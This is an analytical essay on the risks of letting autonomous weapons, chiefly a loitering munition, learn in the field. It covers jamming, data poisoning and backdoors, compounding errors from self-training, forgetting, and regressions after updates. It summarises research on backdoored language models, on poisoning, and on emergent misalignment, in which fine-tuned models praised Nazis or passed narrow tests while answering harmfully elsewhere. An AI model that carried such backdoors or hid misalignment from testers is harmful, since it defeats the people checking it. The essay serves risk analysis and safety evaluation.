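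Speed may not be decisive. Vitaliy Goncharuk, who once chaired Ukraine's committee on artificial intelligence, told The Strategist, the commentary site of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, that the real competition is now in producing more. Armies also adapt without learned software. Drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, and so have no radio signal to jam, now make up 70% of the Ukrainian National Guard's drone fleet, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026).

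### What happened to the Excalibur shells

Advocates of adaptable weapons often cite Excalibur, an American guided artillery shell that does not use machine learning. Gunners enter the target's coordinates before firing, and the shell steers towards them with a GPS receiver and an inertial unit, which tracks its motion. In 2014 DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, estimated the latest version's reliability at 97%, against a requirement of 90%, and described the shell as accurate to within ten metres.

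In Ukraine the shell met Russian jamming, which can drown out the satellite signals or replace them with false ones. The Kyiv Post, summarising a confidential study of nearly 3,000 shells that the New York Times had reported, said the hit rate fell from 55% in January 2023 to 6% that August. The cost of each successful strike rose from $300,000 to $1.9 million. The Washington Post reported a similar fall in 2024, from more than 50% to less than 10% over several months. Patt described a faster fall, from 70% to 6% in six weeks. The slower account deserves more trust because it includes dates and a count of shells.

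The final rate is uncertain because Ukrainian gunners fired far fewer shells in the later months and observers missed many of the impacts. Some guided shells from other countries, including ones that don't use GPS, also lost accuracy, and nobody has explained why. The Kyiv Post suggested that inaccurate target coordinates and skipped programming steps may also have contributed, but jamming is still the most likely main cause.

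The shell's working parts had not become worse since 2014. The enemy had changed the conditions, which is the danger for any weapon whose test results assume an enemy that does not adapt. But Excalibur is weak evidence for machine learning on board, because it has no recogniser to retrain, and no training could tell the shell where it is when its only outside reference is jammed. A different source of information helped other weapons. British Storm Shadow missiles also match the terrain below them with a stored map, and The Washington Post reported that they were less susceptible to jamming. Murdoch (2026), in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*, reports that Russia has since fitted some attack drones with stored images of the ground for the same purpose.

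The JDAM, an American guidance kit for ordinary bombs, is a closer example of what a learned weapon would face. Ukraine began using it in February 2023, and hit rates fell within weeks as Russian forces jammed its guidance. Improved guidance systems arrived in May and helped for about two months. Russian forces then stepped up their countermeasures, and hit rates reached their lowest point in July, though they stayed above 60% for much of the year. Faster learning would have shortened the periods of low accuracy but not prevented them, because the enemy was learning too.

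### When the radio goes dead

Retraining a model and releasing the update requires sending recordings back from the field and delivering the new model to the weapons, and jamming can block both. CSIS describes portable Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment out to 200 or 300 metres, larger ones that cover much wider areas, and a belt of electronic warfare about 60 km deep along the border. CSIS estimates from interviews that software that guides a drone through its last approach without the operator's signal raised the rate of successful strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%.

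The most practical argument for learning on board is that a munition that loses contact can't download a new version or get an analyst's help identifying a strange object. A disguise that appears while the fleet is cut off will keep working until somebody restores the link, unless the weapons can adjust by themselves. Commanders worry about depending on a few links. Yurii Fedorenko, who commands a Ukrainian drone brigade, warned in September 2026 that unless Ukraine finds a replacement for Starlink, a significant number of its strike crews could become ineffective.

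However, the strike figures come from drones that run finished software on board, usually after an operator has picked the target. They show the value of computing without a link, which a frozen model can do, but not the value of training without one. Training without a link would add little for a munition that returns to base every evening, since a technician can load the new version by cable before morning. It would matter much more for an underwater vehicle or a ground sensor left alone for weeks.

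When a lost radio link prevents a weapon from receiving a new model, it also blocks what safe learning needs, including the analyst's labels, the commander's order to stop and any report that the weapon has started to behave oddly. Learning on board would therefore help most when it would be hardest to tell a good lesson from a bad one. West and colleagues, who want the Australian Army to adapt its machines much faster, call adaptation during contact with the enemy "unrealistic with current technology". They recommend making changes between engagements, ideally within 24 to 48 hours of a new observation.

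### Whoever controls the scene can influence the lesson

A weapon that learns in use gets its data from the battlefield, and the enemy arranges much of what is there. Deliberately corrupting the data a model learns from is called data poisoning. Its effects outlast those of camouflage, which fools a model about the vehicle wearing it and stops working when the crew takes it off. Poisoning changes the model's weights, so the model keeps making the mistake after the people who caused it have left.

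The learning version of the munition, for example, treats a radar signal as proof that the object in its camera is an air-defence vehicle. That rule was sensible while only air-defence vehicles gave off such signals nearby. But once an enemy guesses the rule, the signal is no longer reliable ground truth, because the enemy could produce it beside farm lorries without breaking into the software. Training would run as designed and the loss would fall, but farm lorries would begin to score above 0.90.

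An enemy might want the weapon to overlook real targets, which would lose its owner a battle but spare bystanders. A more serious aim is to make it strike the wrong target, perhaps its owner's troops, or civilians whose deaths would disgrace the army that launched it. The enemy could also plant a backdoor, a response that stays hidden until a chosen signal appears. A backdoored model can get a perfect score on an ordinary test because the testers don't know which signal to include.

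In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues measured how much bad data an attacker needs to corrupt a language model. They trained models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch, and included documents meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. About 250 of these documents were enough at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Diluting the bad documents with more clean text therefore gave almost no protection in this experiment, although many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data.

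Those models learned from text before release, and producing gibberish is a much simpler fault than misidentifying a lorry. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies something closer to a weapon that learns in use, image classifiers that adjust their weights to the pictures they receive after deployment. Earlier work had shown attackers doing serious damage to such systems, but often assumed that the attacker could see the model's current weights or other people's pictures. Su and colleagues designed an attack that needed neither. The classifiers were more robust than earlier studies had implied, although poisoning remained a threat. That is mildly reassuring, but an attacker on a laboratory benchmark has only digital pictures to work with, while an army can stage real scenes for weeks and can sometimes recover a crashed munition to see what it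 has learned.

Poisoning also threatens retrain and release. UNITED24 Media reports that Ukraine's drones and other unmanned systems generate more than 50,000 video streams a month, and that the defence ministry adds new training data every day. If a few hundred staged examples could corrupt an image recogniser too, which remains unproved, an enemy could try to hide them in those streams. But analysts on the ground have time to hold back suspicious footage, compare it with satellite pictures or a captured vehicle, and test the new version against a fixed set of lorries before it flies. A munition that learns in flight can apply a false lesson to the next object it meets.

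### Is a frozen model a sitting target?

A good argument for learning in use is that a model that never changes lets the enemy experiment. Suppose the enemy can try five camouflage patterns a week, and each has a 5% chance of fooling the recogniser. After eight weeks, the chance that at least one of the 40 patterns works is 1 − 0.95^40, or about 87%. A pattern that works will then fool every copy in the fleet.

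In an exercise that West and colleagues describe, US Marines got past an AI surveillance system by turning somersaults, hiding under cardboard boxes and walking in single file, none of which appeared in its training data. West and colleagues argue that these tricks would have stopped working on later days if engineers had retrained the system on its failures. That is plausible, but nobody in the exercise tested it.

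Their remedy is to release a new version between engagements, which answers most of the objection because a frozen model is fixed only until the next release. If the munition's owners replaced the model every week, and each new version made useless whatever the enemy had learned about the last one, the enemy's chance of success would be about 23% in any one week. The real chance would be higher, since a disguise that fools one version often fools the next. Owners can also make the model harder to study. CSIS reports that Ukrainian companies encrypt the software on their drones, because an enemy can copy captured hardware within weeks but needs much longer to work out protected code.

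In his testimony, Patt contrasts "fluid" software with "frozen" and blames frozen software for military failure. His example is the F-35 fighter's software, new versions of which can take years to plan, test and deliver. He asks for programmers with the authority and the means to change software quickly. A fleet that received a tested model every few days would give him nearly everything he argues for, even if no weapon in it ever changed its own weights.

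Even a weapon that keeps learning has a fixed learning rule. An enemy who captures one can study what feedback counts as evidence, how much a single flight can change the weights, and what the model forgets. Studying a frozen model shows an enemy how to hide or how to build a decoy that wastes a munition, but the owners can remove the weakness from every copy at once. If the weapon is still learning, the enemy may be able to choose what it attacks next, and the owners may find that each munition has changed in a different way.

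The objection still applies where releases are slow. Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, see strong operational grounds for retraining models on current data from the theatre of war, but warn that the necessary testing can take longer than building the next version. An army in that position might be tempted to let its weapons adapt by themselves, but they would then be changing in flight, still without testing. Hurried retraining on the ground is also risky. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that repeated tuning for one theatre can fit a model so closely to it that the model performs worse in places that were in the training data but that nobody tested in the field. The munition's engineers could retrain the model to cope with this month's tyres and, without noticing, make it worse at recognising vehicles in snow.

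## How errors build up when a system learns from its own experience

A weapon that keeps learning can get worse even if no enemy plants false data. Each update changes the weights the weapon uses to interpret its next experience, so one mistake can lead to others. A frozen model repeats its mistakes but doesn't train on them.

### Training on its own answers

Training requires the right answer for each picture, and a munition in flight rarely has one. If an air-defence vehicle keeps its radar switched off, the munition's receiver picks up no signal to confirm what the camera shows, and without a radio link an analyst can't supply the answer. Some methods let a model train anyway by treating its own most likely answer as correct. Researchers call that answer a pseudo-label. Test-time adaptation is the wider practice of adjusting a model to unlabelled data during use.

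Suppose the recogniser gives a farm lorry a score of 0.60 for "air-defence vehicle". Because that is the more likely answer, it becomes the pseudo-label, and each training step raises the score. In a simple version, a step adds half the gap between the score and 1 to the score's log-odds (the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the score). The score reaches 0.65 after one step, 0.75 after four and just over 0.90 after 18, at which point the munition dives, although the camera has shown only the same lorry. If the lorry had started at 0.40, the same method would have pushed its score towards zero. Training makes the recogniser more confident in its first answer, whether or not that answer is right.

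The damage spreads because the same weights score every object. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) splits each change in the weights into the step that correct labels would have produced and the noise that wrong labels add. The noise worsens the model that supplies the next labels, so those labels contain more errors and add more noise.

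Engineers can make the software learn only from answers above a certain confidence. This removes many bad labels, but it would have helped little with the US Air Force's experimental recogniser, which gave high confidence scores even to its wrong answers.

Even after a strike, it may be unclear what the munition hit. The munition destroys itself on impact, and a second drone may film only smoke and burnt metal. If the software records every burning object as a destroyed air-defence vehicle, a strike on the wrong target enters the training data as a success.

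A system with frozen weights can make the same kind of error if it learns by storing notes. The survey *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) warns that an AI agent can save its own reflections and later retrieve them as if they were facts. The survey treats outcomes from outside the system and corrections by users as stronger evidence of learning.

### A toy model of growing error

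Suppose the recogniser misidentifies 1% of the objects it meets, and that training on every 100 mistakes causes five more in the next round. These figures are illustrative. After n updates:

error rate = 1% × 1.05^n

After 14 updates the rate is 1.98%, nearly double the starting rate. If wrongful engagements grew in the same way, a munition that started at its limit of one in 10,000 encounters would now make about two in 10,000.

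Now suppose that analysts find and correct a share r of the errors in each round. The rate is then multiplied by 1.05 × (1 − r) per round, and it falls only if that product is below 1, which means:

r > 1 − 1/1.05 ≈ 4.8%

Catching one error in 20 is therefore just enough to stop the error rate from growing, and if analysts catch one in ten, the rate halves in about 12 updates. This is encouraging for supervised learning in the field, since steady and fairly modest checking can outweigh slow growth in errors.

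This depends on checks in every round, however. If the munition loses contact for 14 updates, analysts must remove about half of its errors to bring the rate back to 1%. The formula also leaves out new errors caused by drift. If changes in the world add 0.1 percentage points to the rate in each round and analysts catch one error in ten, the rate rises and settles at about 1.8%. They would have to catch one in five to bring it down to about 0.6%.

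The factor of 1.05 won't stay constant either. When most of a model's answers are right, training on them often improves it, so the factor can start below 1. As the labels get worse, the factor can rise well above 1.05, though growth must level off because the error rate can't exceed 100%. The calculation also assumes that analysts make no mistakes and catch every kind of error equally often. In practice they are likely to catch the obvious errors first, after which r shrinks, and some errors may never reach them.

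### No results from the objects it passed over

Nearly all the feedback on a weapon's decisions comes from the objects it attacked. Suppose the munition meets 10,000 objects, including 100 air-defence vehicles, and attacks 70 of those vehicles and one lorry. If a second drone films every strike clearly, analysts have results for 71 objects, and 70 of those attacks were correct. They have no results for the other 9,929 objects, which include the 30 air-defence vehicles the munition did not attack.

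The enemy then adopts a disguise that hides 80 of every 100 vehicles. The munition dives on the remaining 20 and this time on no lorries. Its record improves from 98.6% to 100% correct, even though it now fails to detect most of its targets.

Training on these results also biases the model. When film shows that a strike was wrongful, an update can lower the scores of similar objects. Film never shows that the munition wrongly ignored a vehicle, so no update raises the scores of similar vehicles. Over time the munition becomes more cautious, which is at least safer for bystanders. But if the software counts every burning object as a success, the bias reverses, because almost every result then raises the scores of objects like the one the munition hit.

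A bank has a similar problem, since it never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid their loans. It could find out by lending to a few of them at random. Software that learns by trial and error often does much the same, occasionally choosing an option that it rates as poor. A weapon can't learn this way, because it would have to attack lorries at random to find out what they were.

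Analysts could instead examine some of the objects that the munition passed over, but only about one in 300 of these would be a vehicle. They would find more vehicles by concentrating on objects with middling scores, but they would then miss any vehicle disguised well enough to get a very low score.

### New lessons overwrite old ones

Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of earlier ability caused by later learning. It happens because new and old skills share the same weights. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which introduces a test of how well AI agents learn from experience, traces the finding to 1989 research on networks that learned tasks one after another.

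In the simplest case, the model has one weight, which works best at 1 for recognising vehicles in snow and at 3 for vehicles under tyres. The weight starts at 1. Training only on pictures of vehicles under tyres moves it a tenth of the remaining distance towards 3 at each step, so after 20 steps it is at about 2.8 and the munition has lost most of its skill in snow. The loss does not show this decline because it is measured only on the tyre pictures. A real network has millions of weights, and some combination of them may work well for both tasks, but training on tyre pictures alone does not steer the network towards it.

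*Teaching AI to learn*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, compares this with the human brain, where the hippocampus stores new memories quickly in groups of neurons that overlap relatively little. An artificial neural network has no such separate store unless engineers add one. As partial remedies, engineers can mix stored examples from earlier tasks into each round of training, penalise changes to the weights that mattered most for those tasks, or add new weights for new tasks. In the one-weight example, mixing snow and tyres equally would leave the weight at 2, which suits neither perfectly.

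Such remedies can work well in industry. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) used five years of maintenance data from Bosch, covering 25 product configurations that entered production at different times. The models had to learn each new configuration without getting worse at those still in production, and Bosch's machines generate too much data to keep it all and retrain repeatedly. Methods designed to limit forgetting cut cost-related indicators by more than 40% compared with alternatives such as ordinary fine-tuning and separate models for each configuration. But factory staff can check a model's forecasts in ways that aren't possible with a munition. They see when a machine breaks down unexpectedly, and they can inspect machines that the model judged healthy.

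Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast page from the investment firm Sequoia Capital. He credits the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backprop, and he has co-founded a company to build agents that learn continuously. Charlie O'Neill, who runs model training at the company Baseten, is less optimistic. According to 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese news report on a September 2026 podcast, he said that language models start to lose general abilities after hundreds of small updates with two common training methods. Reinforcement learning preserves more because it changes the weights less, but it also adds little new knowledge for the same reason. A weapon that learned this cautiously might keep its skill in snow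 but be slow to learn about tyres, and learning about tyres was the reason for letting it keep learning.

### Collapse towards a few answers

Many small updates can also make a model give the same few answers to everything. Tent, a well-known method of test-time adaptation, shows how. It adjusts a model to lower the entropy of its answers, which measures how uncertain they are:

entropy = −(sum of p × ln p over all possible answers)

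When a model gives two answers probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, the entropy is 0.67. At 0.90 and 0.10 it is 0.33, and at certainty it is zero. Lowering entropy often helps at first, because a model's confident answers tend to be right more often than its doubtful ones. But a model that answers "lorry" with certainty to every picture also has zero entropy, so minimising entropy does not penalise it.

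Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, tracked ten kinds of object through a long stream of pictures in which every kind was equally common. A method without protection against collapse gave varied answers at first, but then its answers abruptly narrowed, and eventually it assigned none of the ten labels. A munition that collapsed in this way would be useless if its answers narrowed to "not a target", and would dive at the first object it met if they narrowed to "air-defence vehicle".

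*RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) took an image classifier trained on 1,000 kinds of object and tested it on streams of 7.5 million pictures whose defects changed gradually. The paper compared leaving the classifier alone, letting published methods adapt it continually, and resetting it to its original weights after every 1,000 updates. All but one of the published methods left the classifier less accurate than if it had never adapted.

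Averaged over these streams and two shorter tests, the unadapted classifier was right 20.5% of the time and Tent 9.2%. The best published method, EATA, which penalises weights for moving far from their original values, reached 35.5%, and resetting reached 37.9%. Adaptation helped a great deal, then, as long as the model was kept near its original state or regularly returned to it. EATA's advantage also depended on the type of network. With a different one, it scored 38.5% on the medium-difficulty stream, while the same network without adaptation scored 42.0%.

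The length of the test also mattered. A variant of EATA without the penalty looked stable on a stream a tenth as long, where it was right 43.8% of the time. On the long stream of medium difficulty, its accuracy fell to 1.1%, compared with 17.3% for the unadapted classifier. A drone's camera taking 30 frames a second would record 7.5 million pictures, the length of the long stream, in about 69 hours of flight. A fleet of fifty drones that pooled their footage would record as many in under an hour and a half. Frames from one flight are far more alike than the pictures in these tests, so these times only suggest how quickly a fleet could pass through a stream of that length.

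Lim and colleagues tested several adaptation methods from 2025 and found that some still collapsed. On the easiest long stream, one was right 1.6% of the time, compared with 33.9% for the unadapted classifier. The team's own method measures how heavily the model's answers concentrate on a few classes. When the concentration rises above its running average, the software resets the layers nearest the output, where corruption tends to start, and keeps more of what the other layers have learned. On the hardest stream, accuracy was 22.2% with this method, 15.4% with resets at fixed intervals, 12.5% with the same adaptation method but no resets, and 1.3% with no adaptation.

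Sójka and colleagues tested a different safeguard. In many systems, the working copy of the model (the student) learns from labels supplied by a second copy (the teacher). Engineers usually let the teacher follow the student slowly, in the hope of averaging out mistakes. With one common training method, this raised accuracy from 18.0% to 27.3% on a standard sequence of damaged pictures. But when the sequence ran 20 times in a row, accuracy averaged only 7.9%, compared with 31.3% when the teacher's weights were frozen. In another test, an even slower teacher did better than the frozen one over 20 repetitions but fell well below it by 100.

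The methods that held up best in these experiments all kept a frozen copy of the original model. They reset to it, learned from it or measured how far the adapting model had moved from it. This is a good reason to keep a frozen copy of any model that adapts, but it doesn't yet justify using such a model in a weapon. The tests used badly damaged pictures and counted every mistake equally, so their results can't show how often a weapon would engage the wrong target. Even the successful methods were wrong on most of the pictures in the harder tests.

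### Continual learning in leading AI models

The companies that build the leading AI models have mostly avoided these problems by keeping the weights fixed during use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual cycle as train, freeze, evaluate and deploy. Praising a chatbot for a good answer doesn't change its weights. It can carry only text from one task to the next, such as notes, past conversations and saved instructions.

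Learning through text is still unreliable, even with feedback. In *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) gave frontier models sequences of related problems with hidden regularities to discover, and compared each system with a copy that started afresh every time. The best system, which simply kept the full history of its work, gained about a quarter of the improvement available to it. Most of the purpose-built memory systems did worse. In one task, the systems answered questions about an unfamiliar database whose layout changed halfway through. A common failure was to keep early, wrong beliefs even after feedback showed that the answers were wrong. This suggests that outside checks on a weapon will correct its errors only if its learning method uses them properly.

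Newer models took the *Continual Learning Exam* in October 2026, also with frozen weights. The exam has 120 professional tasks, each with five levels that build on one another. The best system, Claude Code running Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks. Feedback and a second attempt added 5.3 percentage points for the median system, but some of that gain might have come from the second attempt alone.

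*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026) reports experiments in which a language model edits its own weights and repairs a damaged copy of itself. Such a model needs an outside check on whether an edit has helped, or it could confirm its own mistakes, as a model that trains on pseudo-labels can.

Companies are also retraining and releasing tested versions more quickly. O'Neill described how the coding company Cursor checks its Composer model against an internal benchmark every five hours, releases the new version if it has improved and discards it if not. Beren Millidge, the chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, said that training one model indefinitely eventually stops improving it, which is why developers keep returning to a new base model. On the podcast *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked what might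 still hold AI back in 2036. Millidge's answer included a failure to solve continual learning, though he thought this unlikely.

### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

Software that never learns can accumulate errors too. On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 Americans. A Patriot air-defence battery protecting the area had failed to track the missile. The US General Accounting Office's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to the way the battery's computer handled time.

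The system's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers. To predict where a missile would appear next, the computer had to convert that count into seconds, and its 24-bit registers made the result about one part in a million too small. The error grew steadily with running time, from 0.0034 seconds after one hour to 0.34 seconds after 100 hours. The radar searched for each missile only within a calculated area of sky called the range gate, which was about 687 metres out of place after 100 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for longer than that, so its radar searched the wrong area and the battery never fired.

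On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army office that maintained the software received Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. A shift of 50% was enough to lose a Scud, and because the shift was proportional to running time, a simple calculation would have put that point at about 20 hours. Army officials didn't make the calculation because they assumed that nobody ran a battery for so long. They released corrected software on 16 February, and five days later they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The correction reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock.

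The Israeli data existed because Israeli commanders had attached recorders to their batteries. American commanders had left theirs off because they feared the recorders would shut the system down.

The Patriot failure is evidence against assuming that frozen software is safe for as long as it runs, but it also shows an advantage of freezing. The error grew at a constant rate and came from code that behaved the same way elsewhere, so measurements from Israel could have been used to predict what would happen in Saudi Arabia. Measurements from one munition that had changed its own weights would be much less useful for predicting how the next would behave. Even with frozen weights, a munition's clock, its estimate of its own position and its list of tracked objects would still change in flight, so testers would have to run it for at least as long as soldiers might. The Patriot's designers had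 expected it to operate for only a few hours in one place.

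## Why each update weakens the evidence from earlier tests

Test results belong to the version of a weapon that produced them. Suppose the loitering munition gets through 30,000 realistic encounters without a wrongful engagement, enough to support its limit of one in 10,000, and engineers install new weights that night. The results are still a true record of the old weights. They count as evidence about the new ones only if somebody can justify a claim about how the two versions differ. (All figures about the munition are again illustrative.)

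*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires that testing used to support a reliability claim be done on the same version of the software. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives the statistical reason, using self-driving cars as an example. The usual formulas treat each mile as a repeat of the same trial, with a constant chance of failure, which fits a "finalised" car in unchanging conditions. After a major update there are two unknown failure rates, the old and the new, and the earlier miles measured only the old one. To use those miles as evidence about the new rate, an assessor needs a justified belief about how the two rates are related.

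Zhao and colleagues allow that a constant failure rate may still be a fair approximation in one situation, where simpler safety software that doesn't learn catches nearly all the dangerous failures. The failure rate of the whole car may then barely change even as its learned parts do. But the learned parts could begin to make errors that the safety software can't catch. So far the munition has no such software, so a score of 0.90 leads straight to a dive.

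### Why a small change in the weights can matter

When programmers change ten lines of ordinary software, they can often trace which other parts depend on those lines and retest only those parts. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) points out that most updates to a neural network change weights across one or many layers. The recogniser has no separate set of weights for lorries that engineers could leave unchanged while they train it on tyres.

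Many tiny shifts can also add up. Suppose the recogniser's last step multiplies each of 10,000 features of a picture by a weight and adds the results to get the log-odds of the score. A farm lorry that scores 0.10 has log-odds of −2.2. If every feature has the value 1 and an update raises every weight by 0.0005, the total rises by 5, to 2.8, and the lorry scores 0.94. The shifts can add up like this because each training step moves the weights in whichever direction raises the score of a tyre-covered vehicle, and a lorry loaded with tyres shares many of that vehicle's features. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, moving the total by only about 0.05 and leaving the score close to 0.10.

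Even retraining on identical data can change which inputs a model gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were right 78.3% of the time, but they gave different results on 10.4% of the pictures.

Most updates leave most behaviour unchanged, and Ugare and colleagues rely on that similarity in their work. It is less reassuring for a weapon that is allowed only one wrongful engagement in 10,000 encounters. A new version could match the old one in 99.9% of encounters and still attack the wrong object in the remaining ten of every 10,000.

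### Emergent misalignment in language models

Language models provide striking evidence that narrow training can have wide effects. In early 2025, Jan Betley of the nonprofit Truthful AI and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. Nothing in the data pointed out the flaws. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the model went on to praise Nazis and suggest murder when asked questions unrelated to code. It gave clearly misaligned answers, meaning ones at odds with human values, 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never did. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

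The study, published in *Nature* in January 2026, reported rates of up to about 50% in newer models, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread harmful behaviours* (2026). Misalignment may arise even without flawed training data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the most upvoted ones caused some too. Some evaluation questions also drew much worse answers than others.

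That unevenness is a problem for testers, because a model can look unchanged on the tests they choose. Carlos Carrasco-Farré told Science Media Centre Spain that a model may keep refusing openly harmful requests while giving harmful answers to innocent ones. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, found a similar gap in a small Google model that accepts pictures as well as text. They trained it on pictures of faces paired with racist answers, then had another AI model score its worst answers to unrelated questions from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. When they let the training adjust the fewest parameters, the model scored 39 on questions with pictures but only 1.2 on text-only questions, close to its level before training, so someone who tested it with text alone would have passed it. In another experiment, only a tenth of the training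 data was harmful, and the score on picture questions rose from 1.4 to 39. The paper gives the same score of 39, with the same margin of error, for both experiments, so one of them may be a copying mistake.

None of this suggests that a munition trained on pictures of tyres would turn malicious. A recogniser only scores images for a few kinds of object and has no opinions that training could corrupt. One leading explanation, from researchers at OpenAI, is that the flawed examples strengthen an immoral "persona" that the model picked up from the human text it first learned from. A network trained only on pictures of vehicles has never learned from such text. Smaller models were also less affected, and GPT-4o mini showed no misalignment unless it was asked for code. Betley's team had chosen the flawed data deliberately, and OpenAI's researchers found that further training could reverse the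 effect.

Tests of the task that engineers trained for may miss a change elsewhere, and only this narrower point carries over. It applies most directly to a weapon that uses a large language or vision-language model to interpret a scene. Wood and Hamilton link to the Quanta article to support their claim that small changes to data or training can significantly shift the behaviour of models with millions or billions of weights. For an ordinary recogniser, research on image classifiers is better evidence.

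### Fewer errors, but different ones

Suppose engineers run the old and new versions of the recogniser on the same 10,000 cases. The old version makes 100 errors and the new one 70. That looks like a simple improvement until they compare the versions case by case:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 9,860 | 40 |
| Old version wrong | 70 | 30 |

The new version has corrected 70 of the old errors and introduced 40 regressions, which machine-learning researchers call negative flips. The error rate fell from 1% to 0.7%, a net reduction of 30 errors, but 110 results changed. If all 70 corrected errors were missed air-defence vehicles and all 40 new ones are lorries that now score above 0.90, the more accurate version makes 40 extra wrongful engagements in 10,000 encounters.

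Yan and colleagues measure regressions as a share of all cases, which here gives 40 in 10,000, or 0.4%. For their two copies of one classifier, they estimated a rate of about 5.2%. Each copy was wrong on 21.7% of the pictures, so roughly a quarter of the second copy's errors would be on pictures the first had classified correctly. Replacing AlexNet, an early image network, with a far more accurate one still caused regressions on 3% of pictures.

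*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) reports that, across five updates between successive language models, the new version got wrong between 2.6% and 55% of the cases that the old version had got right, depending on the models and the test. One new model named the howler monkey as the loudest animal on Earth, where its predecessor had correctly named the blue whale. The 55% came from a mathematics test on which the old model had solved only 449 problems, and the new model scored slightly higher overall.

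These rates are far too high to apply directly to a good recogniser, because regressions can never outnumber the new version's errors, and these models made many errors. For a weapon that updates often, it may matter more that *MUSCLE* (2024) found more regressions when the new language model was only slightly better than the old one. If recognisers behave the same way, frequent small updates would replace many old errors with new ones for each small gain. An update can also make a model easier to fool. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes new versions that fail on manipulated inputs the old version withstood. In the same way, an updated weapon might be fooled by a disguise that did not work before.

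Engineers can reduce regressions but haven't eliminated them. Yan and colleagues trained a new classifier with a penalty for departing from the old one, especially on pictures the old one had classified correctly. Regressions fell from 6.44% of pictures to 2.35%, with almost no change in overall accuracy. A group of networks cut them to 1.70%, but it had about 16 times as many parameters, which would be hard to fit on a small drone. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) found that adding training data alone caused regressions in text classifiers, and that blending the old and new weights reduced them by a factor of up to three.

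Predicting which cases will go wrong is harder. Sheng and Lu tried several warning signs, including the new model's confidence and how far its answers had moved from the old model's, but none was consistently the best. They also tried sending the riskiest tenth of questions back to the old model. This produced a clear net gain in only one of the three updates they report in detail, because the old model got some questions wrong that the new one would have answered correctly.

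A regression in one part of a system may do no harm if another part compensates. *RAGFlip* (2026) examined systems that search for documents and then answer questions from them. Only 15% to 21% of the regressions in the search step spoiled a previously correct answer, but most of the others affected questions the system was already answering wrongly. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) offers more dependable protection, an addition to a model that can decline to answer but can't give a different answer. Similarly, an update to the munition that could only cancel dives would never add a wrongful engagement, but it also couldn't teach the munition to attack vehicles covered with tyres.

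### The operator who knew the old version

People who work with a machine learn when to trust it, and an update can make that knowledge wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, tested this with an online game in which players had to spot defective objects. An AI assistant called Marvin recommended answers and was right 80% of the time. Players could accept a recommendation, earning four cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or work out the answer themselves for no reward. To make money, they had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong.

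Halfway through the 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. Players earned more when the update added no new kinds of error, but when it moved the errors to different objects, they earned less than players whose Marvin had never improved. They recovered as they learned the new pattern, but lost money while learning it. The game used simple shapes and paid volunteers, so it can't show how large the effect would be among soldiers.

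Bansal and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on real records, first with 200 examples and then with 5,000. One that predicted deaths in hospital improved clearly on a standard measure, but it got wrong 60% of the cases its predecessor had got right. They found that penalising new errors during training made updates more compatible, with little loss of accuracy for small gains in compatibility and more for larger ones. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (Martinez, Gal and colleagues, 2020) improved that trade-off by about 20% on average by tailoring updates to individual users.

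Suppose the munition makes errors only at dusk, and its operators have learned to ground it then. An update fixes that fault but introduces errors in recognising lorries in the rain. The operators keep grounding the munition at dusk, although it is now safe then, and fly it in the rain. A test team could warn them about a new version before it flew, but if the munition changed itself in flight, nobody would know to warn them. Tailoring versions to operators, as Martinez and colleagues did, would also give testers a separate recogniser to test for each operator.

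### A month of testing for a week-old weapon

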